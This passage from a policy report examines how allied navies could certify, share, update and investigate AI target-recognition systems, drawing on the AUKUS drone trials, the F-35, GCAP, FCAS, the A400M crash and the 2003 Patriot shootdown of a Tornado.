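Within months, manufacturers had submitted six changes under the new arrangement, and Robinson expected about 70 a year. Italy and Spain had also accepted British evidence for one upgrade. These figures are early, and Robinson warned that recognition was no "silver bullet". Each regulator still had to reach its own required level of assurance, and harmonised rules helped only if countries applied them in the same way.

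Certification of the A400M transport aircraft was more centralised. EATC's *A400M recommended for military certification* reported that a committee of experts from seven partner countries, led by a French engineer and supported by 15 working groups, recommended the aircraft for military certification. The French authority could then issue its certificate. With a joint committee, the partners don't have to compare seven separate assessments afterwards, but they do have to agree on the criteria first.

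### Which steps transfer to learned software

Partners could compare their AI testing organisations in much the same way. A could ask C who chooses the test cases, whether developers see them beforehand and who can stop a release. A could then spend a few days with C's testers. If C's developers choose their own test images, A could ask C to change this or could add its own tests.

A would still have to decide which of C's results apply to A's ships.

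| C's evidence | What A could do with it |
|---|---|
| The launcher's safety stop works | Accept it if A has the same launcher and software |
| Error rates for the recogniser in C's waters | Accept them for those waters and test again in A's |
| Confidence scores match success rates | Check again with A's own images |
| Operators finish their checks in time | Repeat with A's crews and screens |
| C's lawyers approved the system | Read any conditions they share, then do A's own legal review |

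The aviation procedure can skip comparing technical specifications partly because engineers have had a long time to develop them. Pittini and Kourousis trace Britain's design standard for military aircraft to a 1916 handbook of strength calculations. Partners have no comparable code for a recogniser, and American, British and Japanese guidance differs on what developers must show. The partners would therefore have to compare their criteria directly, a step the aviation procedure omits because it would take months.

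Airworthiness also covers only part of the danger. Pittini and Kourousis distinguish certification, which concerns safe flight, from qualification, which concerns whether an aircraft can do its job. Certification covers whether a bomb separates safely from the aircraft, while its accuracy is mainly a matter of qualification. If partners kept that division for an armed drone, they could accept one another's evidence that the drone will not crash while ignoring how often it selects the wrong target. They should therefore treat target recognition as a safety matter.

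Letting manufacturers approve minor changes to AI systems, as the Typhoon's manufacturers can for the aircraft, would be risky. Engineers can usually work out which parts a changed bracket affects, but they can't work out what retraining a recogniser affects. A contractor could reasonably approve a new font on the operator's screen, but every retrained model should go through the partners' tests. A review every four years would also be far too slow for software that partners can retrain during a flight, as the AUKUS countries have done.

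### The AUKUS trials of 2023 and 2026

On 28 April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States flew drones together at Upavon in southern England to find and track military targets. The three teams had developed the AI models jointly and ran them on different countries' drones, according to Naval Technology. They retrained models in flight, added new targets and passed the updated versions to one another.

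The AUKUS trial showed that one country's drone could run another country's model and that engineers could retrain the model during a mission. It did not publicly establish that the retrained model was safer or more accurate. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* calls the trial a success but gives no error rates from before or after retraining.

Later exercises connected more kinds of equipment. In October 2024 the partners took control of one another's autonomous systems between Australia and the United States. In July 2025 they ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to help find submarines. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the exercise with about thirty new systems took place in late 2025, although Global Security Review dated it to February 2026.

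In March 2026, soldiers from the three countries spent three weeks on Salisbury Plain for the British Army's annual warfighting experiment. They prepared for two weeks and then took turns flying missions. Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones divided an area between them, scanned it and sent back images. A British server passed the information to American and Australian servers almost immediately. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes this transfer as the experiment's biggest achievement.

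The partners also worked to agree on what a swarm may and may not do, which bears directly on their differences in doctrine. The British Army's account does not include the rules or the drones' misidentification rate.

The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that the soldiers improved the models through repeated cycles of identification and confirmation, and exchanged retrained models through common standards. This probably helped the drones find targets in difficult woodland, but it can also carry operators' mistakes into the next model. Suppose a drone makes 100 detections, of which 10 are wrong, and the operators reject six of the wrong ones and confirm the other 94 detections. If engineers train the next model on all 94, about 4 per cent of the new examples will have the wrong label. Two allies that receive that model will have the same problem. Partners could reduce the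 risk by having a second person check a sample of the confirmed images, and by testing each new model on images not used for training.

The experiment ended with assessed missions, so the three armies probably know more about performance than they have published. Even a short public table would help outsiders judge progress. It could list the number of detections and mistakes by each country's drones, before and after retraining, without showing images or naming targets.

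### The undersea project

The partners in the undersea project announced on 30 May 2026 will probably have to decide whether to accept each other's tests before they have to design anything together. In the first phase, each country develops its own payloads for a different type of effect, and the others can buy them and fit them to their vehicles. The partners will develop payloads jointly only in a later phase, according to the UK government. The first deliveries will therefore be national products, and each buyer will have to decide how much of the maker's evidence to accept.

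Suppose Britain builds a sonar payload that recognises mines, and Australia fits it to its own vehicle. Even if the connector and messages work, the Australian vehicle might vibrate more or travel faster than the one used in the British tests, which could blur the sonar image and make the recogniser less accurate. Australia could accept the British tests of the electronics but would need to repeat the recognition tests on its own vehicle.

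The project also includes common control systems, shared standards and joint operational concepts. In February the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) listed plans for shared control software, a common baseline for autonomy, and a test and reference environment where the three navies could simulate operations. The test environment could improve safety the most, because the partners could compare results directly if they ran each new payload through the same simulated minefields. They would first have to show that the simulated sonar resembles what each country's vehicles receive at sea.

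The partners were still finalising the list of payloads in June, when David Nockels, the official who leads Australia's work on Pillar II, briefed industry. Nockels also said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* that much of the work is classified, so the partners may have safety results that they haven't published. The published accounts mainly show that the systems can connect and that crews can operate them together.

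### Testing with secret data

Secrecy can also keep evidence from the partners themselves. Pittini and Kourousis note that certifying a military aircraft may require classified data and special security clearances. They found this manageable for the unarmed A400M but expected it to be very different for a fighter. For a recogniser, the secret material may be the test images, the model or its weaknesses.

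| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test on one range | Finding faults between connected systems | Partners see one another's weaknesses, in only a few conditions |
| Hidden test sets | Measuring the recogniser in each partner's waters | Developers can learn from repeated scores |
| Witnessed national test | Checking how carefully a partner tests | The host may choose easy cases |
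| Independent laboratory | Comparing results when partners won't exchange data | Every government must trust it with secrets |

A joint test is hard to replace when A's sensor will guide B's interceptor, because separate tests can miss a delay or mismatch between the two. A joint test also lets crews from both countries work together. But a test range is expensive, and the partners cannot reproduce every sea and season there.

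Hidden test sets, like the one American operational testers keep from developers, suit the recogniser better. C could run each new model on images from its own waters and tell the developers only how many crewed aircraft the model mislabelled, and perhaps whether the mistakes occurred in haze. A and B could do the same, and none of the three countries would reveal what its sensors record.

The developers could still adjust the model to the score. Suppose C's set has 1,000 images, and the developers submit 50 versions that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best will probably have a measured error rate of about 3.5 per cent by chance. With five versions, the lowest measured rate would probably be about 4.2 per cent. C should therefore limit the number of attempts and keep some images for a final test.

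This method also requires giving C a working copy of the model. If the developers fear that C will copy it, they could supply it on a sealed computer that accepts images and returns only labels. The partners can learn little from hidden images about whether operators notice mistakes, so they would need to test their crews separately.

In a witnessed test, A's engineers watch C's testers work and see the results, but take no images home. To stop C from choosing easy cases, the witnesses could pick 300 at random from a list of several thousand. The European aviation procedure has useful rules for such visits. Visitors should have the right clearances and expertise and, where appropriate, sign confidentiality agreements. Each team has to record its own conclusions, even when several countries visit together.

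An independent laboratory could hold the model and all three test sets, and run every test by the same method. This would be especially useful if the partners distrust one another's testers. But the laboratory would need staff cleared by all three governments, and an enemy who broke into it could learn the weaknesses of the whole system. One partner might also suspect a laboratory on another's territory of favouring its host.

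For A, B and C, hidden test sets are probably the best basis, with witnesses at some tests and joint trials before their ships fight together. The laboratory may be worth its cost only if they cannot agree on whose results to believe. If the same model mislabelled 1 per cent of crewed aircraft in B's set and 6 per cent in C's, the images from C's waters might be harder to classify, or C's officers might have labelled some wrongly. A small team with clearances from both countries could examine just the failures, so neither navy would have to hand over its whole collection.

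## Who may inspect, change and update the system

C's hidden images can show how often the shared recogniser mislabels crewed aircraft, but they don't show why, and they don't let C fix it. C's engineers may need to see the training data to find the cause. Somebody then has to change the software, and somebody has to approve the change for every ship that will receive it. Before the first fault appears, the partners need to agree on who may do each of these things.

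### Design authority and five rights of access

The design authority is the body that must approve a system's design and any change to it. Its main job is to know how the parts affect one another. Suppose A asks for the alert to come 4 seconds earlier, so that its operators can finish their checks. A programmer could make the change in an afternoon, but the recogniser would then have to identify drones flying at 50 metres per second from images taken when they are 200 metres farther away. The design authority must find out whether this would cause more wrong labels on all three navies' ships, and it can refuse the change if so.

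Access to a system covers at least five separate rights, and a partner may have some of them without the others.

| Right | What the partner may do | What it cannot assure without the right |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Run the system on its own ranges and ships | Performance in its own waters with its own crews |
| Inspect | Examine the code, weights, training data and test records | That the training data have no dangerous gaps, or that a forbidden mode is absent |
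| Configure | Choose its national setting | That the system follows its own rules and its lawyers' conditions |
| Retrain | Adjust the recogniser with its own data | That it can correct a fault it finds in its own waters |
| Modify | Change the code, screens or connections | That the system can stay safe when sensors, weapons or threats change |

Testing cannot replace inspection. If country A wants a copy with no veto software, testers could leave the operator silent in 300 simulated attacks and see the system hold fire every time, but they would get the same result if the veto software were on board and switched off. To rule that out, A's engineers have to read the code and then check that the copy on the ship came from it.

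A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are much harder to read. But testers who have them can calculate which small changes to an image would confuse the recogniser most, instead of mostly having to guess.

The right to retrain or modify the system is also separate from the right to approve the result. If C retrains its copy and deploys it without further approval, A's and B's tests no longer apply to the version on C's ships. The partners could let each country retrain trial copies freely but require the design authority to approve any version before it goes on a ship.

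### Export controls, secrecy and company ownership

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods or technical information go abroad. In a joint programme, they can apply whenever one partner's engineers send a file to another's. Britain, Italy and Japan tried to make these transfers easier in the GCAP treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme*, signed in December 2023. Article 5 commits them to support transfers among themselves "to the maximum extent possible", subject to their laws and direct national security interests, so a licensing office can still refuse.

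Article 5 covers only items and information generated within the programme. If a company adapted a general image-recognition model that it had trained years earlier with its own money, the adapted model would probably fall under the article, but the original model and its training images would not. The article would not oblige the company's government to help Japan find out whether those images included helicopters. RUSI's *The Global Combat Air Programme* identified intellectual property from outside the programme and Japan's approach to security clearances as early challenges.

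Governments have reason to keep a model's weights secret, as well as its training data, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model and search privately for ways to fool it. A government may let a partner's engineers examine a model in a guarded room but refuse to let them take a copy away. This access would be enough for many inspections, but not for retraining the model during a war.

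Support and upgrades are a core part of a fighter manufacturer's business, as Justin Bronk of RUSI explained in evidence for the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2024). Manufacturers therefore want to keep upgrade work within their own group, even when they design software that outsiders could in principle extend. Governments often back them because they want the jobs at home.

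The best time for partners to buy access to the code, weights and training records is before they choose a supplier. They could ask each bidder to quote a price for a copy, and ask their export authorities to license these types of file for the whole programme. The same access is likely to cost far more once the fleet depends on one company's model.

### The F-35's data laboratories

F-35 partners can configure the aircraft fairly freely but have little freedom to modify it. A Joint Program Office in Washington runs the global programme. Britain committed $2 billion in 2001, which gave it 25 per cent of the votes on design and development. It also has 38 staff in the office. Even so, the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) found the British defence ministry "heavily dependent" on the office's performance.

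The partners have the most control over mission data, which help the aircraft identify, locate and counter threats such as enemy radars. Countries face different threats, so one file will not suit them all. In February 2020 Australia and Britain opened a laboratory for preparing these files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. It stands next to the American laboratory and near one for Norway and Italy, according to AviationPros' *United Kingdom, Australia Open F-35 Lab at Eglin AFB* (2020). King's *Canada raises flag joining international reprogramming lab team* reports that Canadian officers joined later. The staff also verify and validate the files, and can reprogramme the data quickly for "sovereign missions", according to Jennings's *Lockheed Martin to upgrade F-35 mission data lab*.

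The partners have different levels of access, according to Bronk's evidence for the International Relations and Defence Committee's *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025). The United States has the most. Australia and Britain come next and can create and change mission data much more freely than the remaining partners. Italy, the Netherlands and Norway also have a laboratory, but with less access.

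The laboratories let partners fly the same aircraft with their own threat data, so none of them needs a separate version of the jet. Britain also runs its own operational tests after the American ones, which gives it a chance to catch faults that matter mainly to British crews.

But the laboratories still depend on the United States. They are on an American base, and the US Navy has given Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, a contract worth up to $213.3 million to support and expand the laboratory shared by Australia, Canada and Britain, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to add new F-35 Mission Data Load production line*.

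A partner also cannot add a weapon through mission data. Britain needed its Spear 3 and Meteor missiles on the F-35 by December 2024 and now expects both in full service in the early 2030s. The National Audit Office blamed poor supplier performance, the ministry's own contracts and the low priority that the global programme gave Meteor. Chopra's *F-35 Restrictions Pushed Tokyo Toward 6th-Gen Fighter Jet* quotes an unnamed Japanese official who complained of similar delays. The complaint is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the British experience.

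Britain also lacks one of the five facilities it needs for "freedom of action", its term for being able to use the aircraft when and where it chooses. The missing facility would check whether the jets are still stealthy. The ministry stopped construction for three years to save £82 million, and the facility will not open until the 2030s. A country in a joint AI project could make the same mistake by negotiating the right to inspect a model and then not paying for the computers and engineers needed to do it.

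Bronk knew of no hidden switch that would let the United States turn off an ally's F-35s, as some people fear, and pointed out that an enemy who found one could use it against American jets. The United States could withdraw access to the maintenance software, which could make a fleet very hard to operate over time. Bronk thought this was the wrong worry, because a United States willing to do that would also withhold munitions and other help that Britain needs in any serious war. Sophy Antrobus of King's College London added that the programme ties the partners together so closely that cutting one off would hurt the others, including the United States. Antrobus also relayed an academic's argument that an incompetent contractor could do similar damage by accident. A partner that has kept an earlier version it can run by itself has some protection in either case.

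The F-35 arrangement only partly suits learned software. Engineers can add a radar to a mission data file without changing the program that reads it, but retraining a recogniser on new images changes the program itself. A, B and C could therefore copy the F-35 method for settings and lists of permitted targets, but not for retraining. As a compromise, they could freeze most of the recogniser and let each navy train a small final part on its own images. A file comparison would confirm that the shared part was identical on every ship, although each navy would still have to test the whole recogniser.

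### GCAP's promised freedom to modify

Tony Osborne of Aviation Week told the Lords committee in 2024 that GCAP's designers intended to give users more "freedom of modification" than earlier aircraft did. That would be a major improvement on the F-35 if the partners' agreements provide it.

The three governments run the programme through a joint organisation. Its Steering Committee has an equal number of representatives from each country and directs an Agency, which places the contracts and manages the aircraft until disposal. BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and JAIEC of Japan own equal shares of Edgewing, the company developing the aircraft, according to Chopra.

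The Agency can place contracts for requirements that only one or two partners have, so Japan could order a change that Britain and Italy do not want. It also coordinates airworthiness work "in support of national regulations", which leaves approval with each country's authorities.

The convention neither names a design authority nor gives any partner a right to modify the aircraft. It leaves many matters, including the Steering Committee's decision procedures, to further arrangements between the governments. Partners must settle disputes about the convention by consultation, without a court or arbitrator. If Britain wanted to change the target-recognition software and Japan objected, they would have to keep talking unless one of those further arrangements resolved the issue.

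A partner's withdrawal normally takes effect 12 months after it gives notice. The partner still has duties on costs and secrets, but the convention does not entitle it to keep the code or receive updates. Each country's auditors may examine the Agency's documents about activities in which their country takes part. They do so to report to their parliaments, so this right is unlikely to help an engineer who wants a model's weights. A partner's freedom to modify the system therefore depends on the further arrangements, and it should make sure that they cover access after withdrawal.

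The aircraft's design also affects how easily partners can change it. Osborne and Bronk both praised Sweden's Gripen fighter, whose flight software is separate from its sensor and weapons software. Engineers can add a sensor without certifying the flight controls again. Bronk said BAE Systems intended to do the same for GCAP. This would make AI updates cheaper, but the partners would have to test target recognition as thoroughly as before.

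Osborne believed in 2024 that the treaty covered only the crewed fighter and left each country to arrange its own drones. If so, a British pilot might one day direct an Italian drone whose software Britain has no right to inspect.

### Why the FCAS partners dropped their fighter

France, Germany and Spain divided their joint work into seven "pillars", including the fighter, its engine, drones, sensors and a secure network linking them, called the combat cloud. A common plan called Item Zero was supposed to keep the pillars consistent. Dassault of France led work on the fighter, but Dassault and the German and Spanish parts of Airbus each had a third of that work, and all three had to agree.

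Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, wanted the company to lead work on the whole FCAS fighter and choose the subcontractors. *The Restructuring of FCAS* (Archambault, 2026), a policy brief based partly on interviews with officials and industry, found that the need for unanimous agreement paralysed decisions. Reports that Dassault demanded 80 per cent of the work, which the company denies, worsened the dispute.

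Archambault put most of the blame on the governments, which had never agreed on what the aircraft was for. Eight years after the project began, Trappier told French parliamentarians that the partners still had not settled its size. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reported disputes over control, specifications and requirements. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) also cited the division of work and the two countries' different needs.

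None of these accounts lists a disagreement over AI or human control as a cause. Bronk predicted in 2024 that Germany would find it politically difficult to build lethal drones with much autonomy, because its parliament had taken more than 12 years to agree to arm remotely piloted ones. This might have caused trouble later, but the drones were a separate pillar, which Archambault counts among those that recovered from early difficulties.

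Design authority was a more immediate concern. Bronk suggested that Germany probably doubted France would give it a meaningful say over the command system of an aircraft carrying French nuclear weapons. French experts told Archambault that the nuclear parts belonged to France's national programme, so secrecy about them would not affect the common design. That argument holds only if the secret part does not change how the shared part behaves. If a shared recogniser sent its results to a secret French module, Germany could test the recogniser but not how the whole aircraft used those results.

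The engine, sensor and cloud pillars went better, partly because each company controlled its own share. On the engine, Germany's MTU Aero took the front and France's Safran the rear. Work on these pillars stalled when building demonstrators required details of the fighter. A, B and C could similarly make one country responsible for the recogniser, another for the launcher and the third for the screens. They would still need a single design authority for the whole system that can make decisions without unanimous agreement on every detail. Each government would remain free to refuse to use the finished system on its own ships.

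Jennings (2026) reported in *ILA 2026* that joint work was supposed to continue on the other six pillars after the cancellation in June 2026. But Archambault wrote in July that work had largely stopped and that any continuation would need new objectives and possibly new teams. Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing contracts were due to end in 2026.

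In October the head of the French air force, Jérôme Bellanger, said France must "absolutely continue" working on the combat cloud with Germany and other countries. He added that the German air force chief also wanted common operational requirements for the cloud (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*). The French fighter, however, is now a national project, due to fly conventional missions in 2040.

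The future of the joint drones is less clear. France is considering all candidate concepts for a drone to fly with its Rafale fighter, has asked foreign companies for information, and plans a trial in 2028, according to Großwald's *France Opens the Rafale F5's Combat-Drone Escort to All Candidate Concepts* (2026).

CSDS's *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief by Björn Fägersten, suggests that European countries could keep national aircraft and share parts such as engines and a digital backbone. This avoids arguments over the size of a fighter. But the partners would still need a design authority for the backbone, because a change to it could alter which targets appear in every country's cockpits.

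### How partners could release an update

Learned software needs frequent updates, so the partners should agree on a routine procedure and not negotiate each one. It could have six steps, with made-up periods:

1. The developers give every partner 60 days' notice of what they plan to change and why.
2. They supply a record of the changed code, the training data they added or removed, and every tested condition in which the results got worse.
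3. Each partner runs the new version on its own hidden images, and testers repeat any trial that the change could affect.
4. Each government approves the update, approves it with conditions or refuses it.
5. One ship from each navy runs the new version with the launcher disabled before the rest of the fleet receives it.
6. Every ship keeps the earlier version, with its settings and test evidence, ready to reinstall.

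The trial at sea can catch faults that a short retest misses. If the new version mislabels 3 per cent of crewed aircraft and a ship meets five a day, the chance of at least one wrong label in 20 days, or 100 aircraft, is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, about 95 per cent. Each navy needs its own trial ship because a fault may appear only in one navy's waters. The partners might also set a minimum number of hazy days for the trial.

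The earlier version, if kept as a fallback, may not be able to read messages in a new format or work with a replaced sensor, so engineers should practise going back to it in port. It also still has whatever fault the update corrected. If version 5 fixed a weakness in haze, a ship that returns to version 4 should require approval for every target in haze.

Sixty days is too long to leave open a security hole that an enemy might already know about. The partners could allow security fixes within a few days if the developers leave the recogniser's weights unchanged and testers complete the normal checks afterwards. Withdrawing a dangerous version in an emergency needs a separate, even faster procedure.

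### When A installs an update and B refuses it

Suppose version 5 finds more drones at night but raises twice as many false alarms over fishing boats in B's strait. A installs it and B stays with version 4. Both decisions may be right, since each navy is choosing the safer version for its own waters.

Retraining A's model can change how often labels with a confidence score of 0.9 are correct. When the ships exchange targets, B's software may then give A's labels too much or too little weight. Every message should therefore carry the model's version number, and the receiving ship should have data on how reliable that version's scores are.

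The navies also have to repeat their joint trials. Four of the six pairings of one country's sensor with another's launcher involve A, so A's update requires 1,200 new runs. If the three navies update one at a time, they will need 3,600 runs in total, compared with 1,800 if they update together.

B should be able to refuse the update, because no partner can accept the risk on its behalf. A should be able to update its own ships, since otherwise B could force A to keep a version that A considers dangerous. But neither can insist that the other connect to it. Until testers have checked the two versions together, the ships could share tracks without labels, so that each system identifies the target for itself.

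The agreement also needs a time limit on support. Developers might repair security holes in version 4 for 12 months at shared cost, then charge B for any further support. This would give B time to explain its objection and the developers time to fix the problem with fishing boats. If B still refuses after several updates, it effectively has a separate national version and should budget for maintaining it.

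If version 4 has a fault that could make B's launcher fire at A's helicopters, A has reason to stop sending targets to B and to keep its aircraft out of range. B may see this as pressure to accept the update. The partners can make the decision less political by agreeing beforehand on an error rate above which any of them may disconnect.

### The AI supplier as another party

The partners may buy their model from a company that sets its own conditions. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how such a supplier can influence military decisions without formal command. The supplier can train the model to refuse certain requests, change its behaviour in an update, suspend access, or withhold information that would explain a result. Military users may also gradually adapt their work to what the model allows.

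A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made this problem public. In July 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

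In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

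A government can argue that a state answers for what its forces do, so its own institutions should decide which lawful uses to permit. A commander also cannot base a plan on a tool that its supplier might restrict during an operation. A supplier can reply that it knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and that it should not have to help build something it considers dangerous or wrong.

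To assure safety, the partners need to know why the supplier imposed each restriction. If the supplier forbids target selection because the model often misidentifies people, the restriction reflects the conditions in which the model works, and removing it from the contract will not make the model more accurate. If the supplier objects to a use on principle, the restriction is not evidence about the model's error rates. The partners may also react differently to the same restriction. For example, A might welcome a supplier's ban on veto mode, while B might object that a foreign company was setting its doctrine.

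Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. Governments would own the surrounding software, which would assign tasks, apply limits, keep records and require a person to authorise any serious action. The model would only provide analysis in a standard format. Before buying a model, a government would ask whether the mission could continue if the supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Allies could use different models if their records, limits and authorisation steps were compatible.

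The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu did not test it. Its main difficulty is that evidence about one model does not transfer to another. If A, B and C wanted a spare recogniser ready for use, they would have to test it under the same four permitted combinations of settings. That would take another 1,200 runs, many of which they would have to repeat after each update. A fallback that would need less testing is a simpler mode without the model, in which operators identify every target themselves and the ship handles fewer at once.

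The partners could also require a copy of the model on their own computers, so that the supplier could not suddenly cut off their access. They would still need the right and the skill to retrain it, or the copy would slowly become less useful as enemy drones changed.

Making models easy to replace also makes it easier for a government to drop a cautious supplier for a more permissive one. That is a benefit if the first supplier's conditions were unreasonable, but a danger if they reflected real weaknesses in the technology. The partners could guard against that danger by writing the restrictions they agree on into their programme agreement, so that they apply to every supplier's model.

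## Stopping, reporting and investigating failures

However well the partners test each update, one of their ships may fire at the wrong target or let an attacker through. The other two navies will be running much the same software, so their governments will have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to keep using it. They will depend on the first navy to tell them what happened.

### Four causes of the same accident

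Suppose B's system fires at a rescue helicopter. The cause determines who has to correct it.

| Cause | What might have happened | Who corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A damaged sensor sent the recogniser distorted images | Engineers |
| Correct behaviour under a bad rule | B's setting treats any slow aircraft without an identity signal as a drone, and the helicopter's transmitter was broken | The officers who wrote the setting |
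| Operator error | The screen showed a helicopter, and the operator had time to stop the launch but didn't | Trainers and screen designers |
| Enemy interference | An enemy sent B's ship a false position for the helicopter | Security engineers |

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a longer list of causes, including coding errors, poor communications, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the list from the 2012 edition, and the 2023 edition repeats it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Several causes can contribute to one accident, so investigators should not stop at the first one they find.

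It is hard to say what counts as a malfunction in learned software. If B accepted a recogniser that mislabels 1 per cent of crewed aircraft, B's assurance case already allows for occasional wrong labels, so a single one doesn't mean the software has broken. Investigators need to know whether the rate has risen, which one event can't show. At the accepted rate, a ship that meets 300 crewed aircraft would get about three wrong labels on average. Eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 80 sets of 300 encounters, so they would be good evidence that something had changed.

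### When partners disagree about whether anything failed

All three navies would call the shot at the helicopter a failure, but they would disagree about other events. If B's system destroyed a real drone that nobody had checked, A would say that human control failed, while B would say that the system worked. If A's operator were still checking a drone when it hit the ship, B would call that a failed defence, although A's system followed its rule exactly.

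The American definition of an unintended engagement does not settle the first case. It covers damage to people or objects that "human operators did not intend to be the targets". B's operator had no intention about that particular drone, but B's captain switched on veto mode intending the system to destroy drones. An American lawyer would probably consider the captain's intention enough to make the engagement intended, but A might not.

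The partners could easily miss errors that an operator catches. Suppose A's system labels a light aircraft as a drone, and A's operator notices and rejects the target. For A, approval mode has worked as intended and there is nothing to report. On C's ship, the same label would have led to a launch without anyone's approval. C therefore needs to hear about mistakes that were harmless on A's ship.

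The partners can avoid arguing over the word "failure" by listing the events that each navy must report:

- a launch at anything other than a permitted target
- a launch without an approval that the ship's setting required
- a drone label on a crewed aircraft, even if nobody fired
- an attack that hit a ship while the system was switched on
- a stop order that took effect late

A navy that reports one of these events does not admit that it did anything wrong.

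### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight groups of contributory factors.

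The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for this classification were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado matched them as it began to descend towards its base. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

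An electronic identification system should have corrected the mistake. Allied aircraft carried equipment that answered a coded signal from the ground, but the Tornado didn't reply. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and some power failures gave no cockpit warning. The battery could send the encrypted signal, but its crew had not loaded the codes for the simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

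The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. This meant they could not see the full picture of friendly aircraft. The board believed they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with that picture.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board found that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

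The American investigation also concluded that the crew had followed the rules. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators blamed a failure in the aircraft's identification equipment. They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The British government put more emphasis than the American government on what was wrong with the rules. In the table's terms, the accident combined a malfunction in the aircraft with correct behaviour under a bad rule.

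The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Patriots also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people, including the Tornado's crew.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot units, so the board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With 2 million opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would produce two wrongful engagements. The board found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

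Requiring approval is little protection if the operator sees the wrong information. The Patriot crew chose to fire, and it had about a minute, five times the 12 seconds that A wants for each check. Given these findings, A, B and C should also base each ship's classification rules on the aircraft and weapons in its area. A ship that loses the shared picture of friendly aircraft could switch to a stricter setting, unless it is under attack.

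The case does not settle the dispute between A and B, because B can cite the nine missiles and A can cite the friendly aircraft. The board's advice depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft a crew expects to meet. The inquiry also did not blame a clash between British and American doctrine. People wrote the criteria the Patriot used, so its record is weak evidence about the error rates of learned software.

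### Missing engine data on the A400M

On 9 May 2015 an A400M transport aircraft, a model commissioned jointly by seven countries, crashed near Seville on a test flight before delivery, killing four of its six crew. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) described extracts from the Spanish military investigators' confidential report.

When Airbus workers tried to install engine software on the ground, the first attempt failed and wiped data that three of the four engines needed. Later attempts did not restore it. The pilots received no warning before take-off. According to people familiar with the inquiry, the three engines froze at maximum power, then locked at idle when the crew reduced thrust.

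The ship-defence system could have a similar fault if a national setting failed to load. If A's settings file were missing and the common core defaulted to veto mode, A's ship could go to sea in a mode that A forbids, with a screen that looks normal. The system should therefore check its files at start-up, display the active setting and keep the launcher disabled if any file is missing.

The engine makers had warned Airbus and Europe's civil aviation regulator in October 2014 that installation errors could erase engine data, possibly without alerting technicians. The Spanish investigators found that the measures taken in response were insufficient. Partners should therefore require a reply to each warning that states who will take the next step and by what date. A duty to send warnings would not have been enough here, because the engine makers did send one.

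Airbus and the engine consortium also disagreed over who should have installed the software. The consortium relied on civil rules and Airbus on military ones, and Spanish officials supported Airbus. A joint programme can settle this beforehand by naming who may install each file and who checks it afterwards.

Airbus and its customers disagreed about when the A400M should fly again. AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015) reported that Airbus had found no similar fault in the aircraft it had delivered and saw no reason for operators to ground them. The Royal Air Force still wanted to get more data through the Spanish investigators before flying its two A400Ms.

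### The Osprey crash off Japan

On 29 November 2023, a US Air Force Osprey tiltrotor aircraft crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. Japan has 14 Ospreys of its own, which it bought from the United States and did not help to design.

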